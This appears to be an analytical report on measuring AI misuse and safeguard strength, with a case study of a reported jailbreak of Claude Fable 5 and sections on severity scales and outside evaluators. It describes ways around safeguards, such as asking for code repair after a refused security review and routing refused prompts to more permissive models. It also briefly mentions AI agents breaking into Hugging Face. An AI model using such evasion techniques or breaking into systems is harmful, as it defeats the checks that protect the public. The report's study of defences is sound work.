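Misuse can also disappear from one company's count by moving elsewhere. Anthropic banned the people running the platform for virus researchers, but they were back within days. They then changed the platform so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Anthropic would then record fewer blocked requests, even though the researchers still got their answers from other models. OpenAI describes a similar limit in a propaganda case, where part of the network kept posting on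 X after losing its ChatGPT accounts.

When someone trying to misuse a model switches to another one, the switch is sometimes evidence that the first model's safeguards work. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable by training on its answers. They gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. A researcher planning dangerous experiments on bird flu likewise worked only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, where the biology safeguards were less strict. When people compare safeguards in order to avoid them, the developer can learn which ones they consider stronger, and these people have no reason to flatter the developer.

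Apart from one case of such copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the eight months it covered. The strict safeguards may explain this. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, less than three months before the period ended, and nobody knows what misuse the investigators missed. Some users are very hard to detect. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties spent a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model, so the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. The platform for virus researchers used a service whose terms prevented Anthropic from storing the conversations.

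Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel, not typical misuse, so nobody can use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. A systematic search gives a better idea of what is typical. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published biology cases would probably have led readers to expect something worse.

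### Public incident databases

Outsiders have to rely mostly on public information. The AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020, collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI and has passed 1,000 incidents. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles. It distinguishes incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm.

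Both collections depend heavily on the press, so they can't record a harm that nobody wrote about. A state-sponsored break-in makes news around the world, but a pensioner who loses $500 to a romance scam run with a chatbot may not even tell the police. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. People were using AI more and journalists were writing about it more, so the rise alone doesn't show that AI became more dangerous per user or that safeguards got worse.

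The counts also depend on what the editors treat as one incident. OpenAI's announcement of October 2026 led to articles in Singapore, India and the United States about two operations, which could be counted as one incident or two. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts could appear in a database as a single case or not at all. A developer could also make its record look better by publishing fewer threat reports.

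These databases are of little use for choosing between two classifiers. They cover everything from self-driving cars to faked videos, and news articles rarely include the model version or the safeguards that were running. The databases are better for finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. A developer that learns of a new kind of fraud from one of them can build a test for it before its own investigators find a case.

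### Reporting laws

Reporting duties should reduce the influence of the press, since a company has to report a serious incident whether or not a journalist has noticed it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

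The law defines such incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They also include theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. The espionage campaign involved a handful of break-ins and no reported injuries, so it probably would not have qualified, and neither would most of the other cases in the companies' threat reports.

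The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These can include a single death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

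Neither California's law nor the AI Act has yet produced a public count of incidents. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries until 1 January 2027. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the reports it receives about general-purpose models. Even a complete count would help other developers choose better safeguards only if it recorded which safeguard failed in each incident and how.

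## A case study: how one reported jailbreak changed Claude Fable 5

For one incident, the public record shows which safeguard failed and what the developer changed afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after launch because the US government, alarmed by a reported jailbreak, had put the model under export controls. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique but also interrupted more programmers doing legitimate work.

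### The evidence at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations that defend computer networks. It made Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers that routed cybersecurity requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

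Anthropic said at launch that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* adds that participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks.

A thousand hours is a fairly short test. In the 2025 public demo, people found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5's classifiers had been as easy to break, 1,000 hours of attacks would have turned up no universal jailbreak about 76% of the time. The comparison is rough because the demo was about chemical weapons, but the bounty alone couldn't show that Fable 5 was harder to break than the demo system.

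Anthropic had other evidence. Its automated attacker could make 400 moves and rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, mostly on simple tasks. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, both plain and disguised with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. FAR.AI's static test in July found no universal jailbreak. The least reassuring result came from the UK AI Security Institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

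These tests mostly measured whether an attacker could get a harmful request past the classifiers. They were less likely to expose requests that look harmless but have answers an attacker could use. Amazon's researchers found roughly this kind of request.

The classifiers were also blocking a lot of harmless requests. Anthropic's early data showed no diversion to Opus in more than 95% of sessions, so almost one session in 20 could have had one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a diversion the day after launch.

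### From launch to suspension

The first public claim of a jailbreak came almost immediately, from the hacker Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, but in Anthropic's view this didn't bypass the separate classifiers. No outside tester has publicly settled the dispute, and Anthropic announced no change to its safeguards because of it.

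The report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had a very different effect. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about its findings on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to do so. The export controls arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

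The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The government has said little publicly about its reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other models didn't raise the same concern because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness"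 and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

Politics may also have played a part. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relays a report that the administration disliked Anthropic's choice of outside reviewer, Katie Moussouris, whom it saw as a "radical Democrat".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Much of the disagreement was about what a jailbreak proves. Officials worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic pointed to how little the researchers had obtained from the model.

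### What the Amazon researchers found

Moussouris founded Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

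A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws, as Kahn points out. Anthropic also says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but both may be describing the same code, since checking a repair often means trying the attack.

Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

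Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about the technique itself. A program might have 100 flaws, 90 of which any recent model can find and ten of which only Mythos can find. A researcher who tries the technique on five of the easy flaws will see weaker models do just as well, but the same request might still get Fable 5 to reveal the ten hard ones. Anthropic had described the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed as minor, relatively simple and already known, so they were probably easy ones. The comparison covers only the flaws in the report, so it can't show whether the technique would have worked on harder ones.

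Moussouris mainly objected that nobody could fix this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, who find, repair and test flaws every day. She also expected foreign and freely downloadable models to match Mythos within months, so the controls would do little to slow attackers. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. She said her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of how serious the jailbreak was. Nearly everything the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and a reviewer it chose.

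### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

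The 99% figure shows that the classifier does what Anthropic trained it to do, but not whether it would still work if an attacker reworded the request or split it up. In the rapid-response experiments, retraining worked much less well on unseen variants than on close copies. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for variants of Amazon's technique.

The company admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much better the classifier has become at recognising attacks and how much it just blocks more of everything. Some false alarms may be unavoidable, because an attacker and a defender can send the same code with the same request. If one in 1,000 such requests comes from an attacker, a classifier that blocks 99% of them will turn away about 989 honest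 users to stop that attacker.

Stopping the attacker may not achieve much, either. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit. A blocked attacker would probably get much the same help from Opus 4.8 with the flaws in Amazon's report. The classifier offers real protection only where Fable 5 can find something that Opus 4.8 can't.

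After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Finding flaws that other models can already find is in the second-mildest group, "low-risk dual use", and repairing simple or already identified flaws is in the benign group. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in the low-risk group but still blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. The group it means to block includes finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. When a request asks for code to be repaired, a classifier can't easily predict how hard the flaws will be to find, which may be why Anthropic blocked so broadly.

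So the new classifier looks mostly like a fix for one incident. It may also have kept attackers from using repair requests to find much harder flaws, which would justify some inconvenience, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

The best outside evidence comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was well protected, but because CAISI judged both sets the same way, it doesn't show that the new classifier improved them. Anthropic's summary of the tests also gives no figures, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as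 saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos and now get a weaker model for everyday defensive work. She also warns that every American developer now faces pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar treatment. The government's complaint that Anthropic should have reacted faster adds to this pressure. A company that can lose its best product overnight has good reason to block whatever a report describes, even if it thinks the report is wrong.

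### What Anthropic allowed again in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). It now lets users search source code for flaws. Requests to write exploits, break into networks as a test or search compiled programs for flaws still go to Anthropic's Opus models. Much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get in June was therefore an advertised use less than three months later.

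Anthropic says it made the change to support defensive work and respond to customers' complaints. Competing models may also have improved enough over the summer that using Fable to find flaws gave attackers less of an advantage. The policy change reversed much of the June repair's effect.

Anthropic reports a 60% improvement in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards over the previous ones on Fable 5, which presumably included the June classifier. If that classifier had doubled interruptions from 10 to 20 per 1,000 sessions, for example, a 60% cut would leave 8, only a fifth fewer than at launch. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to calculate how much of the improvement just reverses any increase the June classifier caused.

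### Two scales for grading jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

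AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that better reporting channels were overdue because public safety depends on outside researchers being able to report what they find. But a programme that accepts any cybersecurity jailbreak, however narrow, will attract many minor reports, so staff need a way to decide which ones justify changing a safeguard.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for instance if there is no quick fix or the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

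The Frontier Model Forum published its own draft scale in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that it closely resembles the one from Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum. The Forum scores each question from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

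| Question | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum's draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. The top score means expert-level output with severe consequences | Zero means no better than existing tools. The top score means roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it help with? | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability | Zero if it works for one action or target. The top score requires at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
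| Ease of weaponisation: how much work remains for the attacker? | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI models | Zero if an expert has to steer it. The top score means that a novice can run it with little effort |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get the technique? | Zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Full marks if it is public | Zero if finding it takes heavy spending or special access. The top score means that anyone can look it up |

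The first question matters most on both scales. The Forum treats capability gain as a floor and a ceiling for the rating. In an example from Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little because criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, but that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies.

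Based on Anthropic's own findings, Amazon's jailbreak would apparently have scored zero for capability gain, so the grading would have stopped at CJS-0. It would have scored much higher on some of the other questions, because the request was simple and made headlines within days. An official who believed that the technique could unlock Mythos's special abilities would have given it a high score for capability gain as well. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but both sides would have seen from it that they needed to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find.

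### How a grade can mislead

Anthropic proposes to base its response on a jailbreak's severity grade. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it would start adding preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A jailbreak graded CJS-0 might lead to no change. Developers therefore have an interest in low grades, and Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which a grade of CJS-0 would have helped it.

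The easiest way for a developer to get a low grade is to test a reported technique only on flaws that every model can find. It will then measure no capability gain, whatever else the technique might unlock. The rule against lowering a grade wouldn't help, because the provisional grade would already be too low. A developer could also treat one broad technique as several narrow ones, each with a low score for breadth.

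Secrecy also lowers a jailbreak's grade. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. That makes sense when deciding how urgently to respond, since attackers can't use a technique they don't know about. But a developer can then lower the grades with non-disclosure agreements, without making any safeguard harder to break. The Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, depends more on the resources needed to find the technique, which are harder for a developer to manipulate.

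Researchers who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive if fame or money depends on the grade. They can pick the most alarming example, present several tricks as one general method, or publish the technique, which raises its discoverability score. Cheating would be harder for either side if a tester independent of both tried each technique on a hidden set of easy and hard flaws.

Even honest grades are a poor way to compare safeguards, because they change when the safeguards don't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would receive a high grade, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Grading jailbreaks against the tools currently available is sensible for deciding what to repair first. But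 as freely available models improve, the number of jailbreaks graded severe could fall every year even if no developer strengthened its safeguards. One company could also lower the grades of jailbreaks found in everyone else's models by releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards.

Anthropic already uses the grades to describe how well its safeguards work. In June it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, after its own tests, work by two outside organisations and automated attacks by Gray Swan. The second claim may be weaker than the first, because a universal jailbreak that took an expert months to find, and that the expert kept secret, would score zero for discoverability and might not count as critical.

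## What developers' own documents say decided the choice

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the model had no known critical-severity jailbreak. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections they plan to have once their models can do certain dangerous things. Outsiders have to rely largely on these documents to learn why a company kept or replaced a safeguard.

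### Anthropic's case for its ASL-3 protections

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. Its framework required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out.

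Anthropic's framework required the safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model and to meet seven criteria, including red-teaming, monitoring and fixing jailbreaks quickly. It set no numerical target, which Anthropic thought unworkable because nobody has solid statistics on how likely AI is to help somebody build such a weapon. Anthropic took the standard to mean finding the most likely paths to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them, and judged that it had met it, but conceded that other people might read the standard more strictly.

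Anthropic worried most about a novice using a jailbreak from the internet, who would have to ask the model dozens of questions over weeks or months. To show that this had become much harder, Anthropic combined attacks by people, stored tests, a trial with novices and plans for monitoring.

Much of the evidence from human attackers came from tests of other systems. The public demo, in which every winner needed at least 33 hours, tested classifiers for chemical weapons, while Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. The jailbreaks that people found in the newer classifiers before launch mostly produced heavily degraded information, but Anthropic didn't report how many people had tried or for how long.

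Anthropic connected the older evidence to its new classifiers partly by testing them against known jailbreaks. It applied these to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 attacks, or roughly 400 per question. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the attacks, so about 30 got through. The score would be the same whether one technique had worked on all 25 questions, making it a universal jailbreak, or many techniques had each worked only once or twice, making none of them much use to an attacker. Anthropic published no breakdown of the successful attacks by technique.

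The classifiers also blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two public biology tests. Anthropic reasonably didn't aim for 100%, because both tests leave out the most dangerous questions. A higher score therefore wouldn't necessarily have been better, and Anthropic didn't say what score would have been too low.

The trial measured how much a jailbreak helps. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet search group, even though it got an extra day because of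 technical problems.

Comparing people's plans comes closer to measuring real harm than counting harmful answers does, and the result suggests that the jailbreak made the model much less useful. But the groups were small. A standard comparison of two groups of eight has an 80% chance of showing a significant benefit over internet search only if the jailbroken model improves people's plans by about one and a half standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The model may therefore have helped somewhat without the comparison showing it. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

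The rest of the argument was about speed. Anthropic could train a new classifier on a reported jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though deploying it might take days. It also paid outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer.

One day in five to ten is still 36 to 73 days a year. A novice with a 60-day project could expect 6 to 12 days of access, which is enough time to ask dozens of questions. Anthropic assumes that novices need advice throughout a project, so gaps in access would hinder them, but it admits some uncertainty about this. The forecast is a judgement with no published calculation behind it, but it is one of the few claims in the argument that later events could prove wrong.

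### What the current policy requires

Anthropic has since changed the commitments in its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. A February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

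Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had earlier reported that Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, then released Opus 4 without fully doing so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define which capabilities would call for ASL-4. Policies in a new field need revising, but a company that can rewrite its own standard can meet it more easily that way than by improving a safeguard.

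In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The table compares the evidence in the 2025 case with the evidence listed in the 2026 policy's plan for chemical and biological misuse. A blank means the plan doesn't list that kind of evidence. The last column covers what OpenAI has published about its own practice, including its statement that independent tests supplement those under its own framework.

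| Evidence | Anthropic's ASL-3 case, 2025 | Anthropic's plan, 2026 | OpenAI's published practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tests | Compare new classifiers with old ones | | Check new models for disallowed content |
| Bounties and red-teaming | Show that jailbreaks take expert effort | Keep assessing the threat of jailbreaks | Private bounty for biology jailbreaks |
| Government and independent testers | Help define the threat and test the classifiers | | Supplement OpenAI's own tests |
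| Live traffic | Find jailbreaks and false positives after launch | | Forecast a new model's behaviour from replayed conversations |
| Incidents and misuse | Watch for jailbreaks in circulation | Watch for jailbreaks in circulation | Investigate misuse to refine defences |

The plan gives no method for checking that newer classifiers are "at least as robust", and bounties would be a slow way to check. Anthropic would need roughly 20 high-risk finds against the old design to have about an 80% chance of noticing that a new one was twice as easy to break. At the rate of such finds against the production design in Anthropic's bounty, that would take nearly four million queries against each design, compared with the 198,000 that the production design had received.

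Anthropic keeps reducing how much its safeguards block. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. Live traffic can confirm the fall in blocks within days, but not that the safeguards are equally robust.

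The policy's plans for models that could automate AI research also include a more ambitious goal. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants together. That would give staff faster feedback on new designs, but the company would have to keep the bounty running to know whether it had reached the goal.

### Running a test, passing it and acting on it

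Developers' documents often mention a test without saying whether the model or safeguard had to pass it. In 2024 the American and British government institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that jailbreaks produced "answers that should have been prevented", a result consistent with earlier research on AI models. Anthropic still released the model, so resistance to those jailbreaks evidently wasn't a condition of release.

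Statements about outside testing can be just as hard to interpret. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the two government institutes and three private organisations as testers of its o3 model and described their work as extra validation. Anthropic writes in its card for Fable 5.1 that outside testers' input contributes to launch decisions. Neither statement gives a result that would have delayed the launch. In 2025 the two companies also ran jailbreak and other safety tests on each other's models, but OpenAI says the models were already public, so the results couldn't have affected their release.

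The closest thing to a pass mark in the ASL-3 case was the comparison on old bounty attacks, where the new classifiers outscored the prototype. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, so doing at least as well is a sensible requirement, but Anthropic didn't present it as a condition of launch.

The thresholds that decide which protections a model needs can also be vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that Fable 5.2 didn't need the protections for the next level of biological risk, but complained that nobody could tell what test result would have triggered them.

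Government testers found a weakness that led Anthropic to redesign a safeguard. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that got past the company's usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching only that jailbreak. The document doesn't name the new structure, though the classifier that reads requests and answers together would fit the description. It also gives no figures from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much stronger the safeguard became.

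The testers had much more help than an ordinary attacker would. Anthropic gave them prototypes, models without safeguards, internal documents and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. So the time they took to break a classifier is a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would take. But the extra access makes it easier to find faults while the developer can still change the design.

Anthropic (2026) has planned since October 2024 to update its classifiers with data from monitoring, incidents, bounties and red-teaming. One of Fable 5's safeguards changed for a different reason. Anthropic had planned to give worse answers, without saying so, to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that critics found this on page 13 of the system card and objected so strongly that Anthropic changed the safeguard the day after launch. Anthropic now openly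 passes such requests to a weaker model. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 notes that an earlier version described the original safeguard. Better test results wouldn't have satisfied the critics, because they objected mainly to the secrecy.

### What outside assessors may publish

The public learns more from an outside test if the tester can publish a bad result. In October 2026 Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval. The only evaluator at the top level is METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams.

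NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Working inside a company can help evaluators find security flaws. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

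SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is the evaluator closest to the question of biological misuse, but it has less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Yet Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers freedom to publish without prior restrictions one of four things an evaluator of leading models needs. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

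In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to give them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

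Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. If an employee told Apollo that a safeguard often fails, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

These terms disappointed researchers because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that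 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Access alone may not be enough when there is a lot to read. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, outside investigators had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

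OpenAI's new assessments focus on whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards during training and internal use would catch them. Even if the assessors can publish everything, the assessments are unlikely to show which classifier best stops jailbreaks. The same is true of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Google, Meta and xAI have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If those evaluations cover the companies' protections against misuse, they could produce more public evidence about them.

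### Redactions and omissions

Redactions can prevent readers from checking a conclusion. In the public version of its ASL-3 case, Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models and its documentation of how it protects models on other companies' platforms. The withheld material bears on two of the seven criteria. Without the threat models, readers can't judge whether the 25 biology questions in the stored test resemble what an attacker would need to ask.

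A reviewer who sees the full version can partly make up for this, because readers no longer depend only on the company's word, though they still have to trust the reviewer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on private evidence, and it published its original and updated reviews together so that readers could compare them (METR, 2026). In its report on the four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

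Anthropic promises in its policy to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and to try to give a brief reason. The policy automatically requires an outside review only if a report both omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions and covers a model that meets the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A heavily redacted report on models below that threshold wouldn't trigger the requirement, even if those models could help somebody build a known biological weapon. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can still request one.

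Companies also choose which tests and changes to describe, and readers can't see what was left out. A developer might change ten safeguards in a year, two because of a bounty and eight because customers complained, and write about only the two bounty changes. Readers would then think bounties decided most of its choices. Companies also have more reason to describe a jailbreak they have fixed than one they haven't.

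A developer's account is more convincing when an outsider can confirm it. For example, the AI Security Institute published its own description of breaking Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed the result. Before testing a safeguard, developers could also announce which results would make them delay a launch. Outsiders could then tell whether the safeguard had passed, even if the developer kept the attacks secret.
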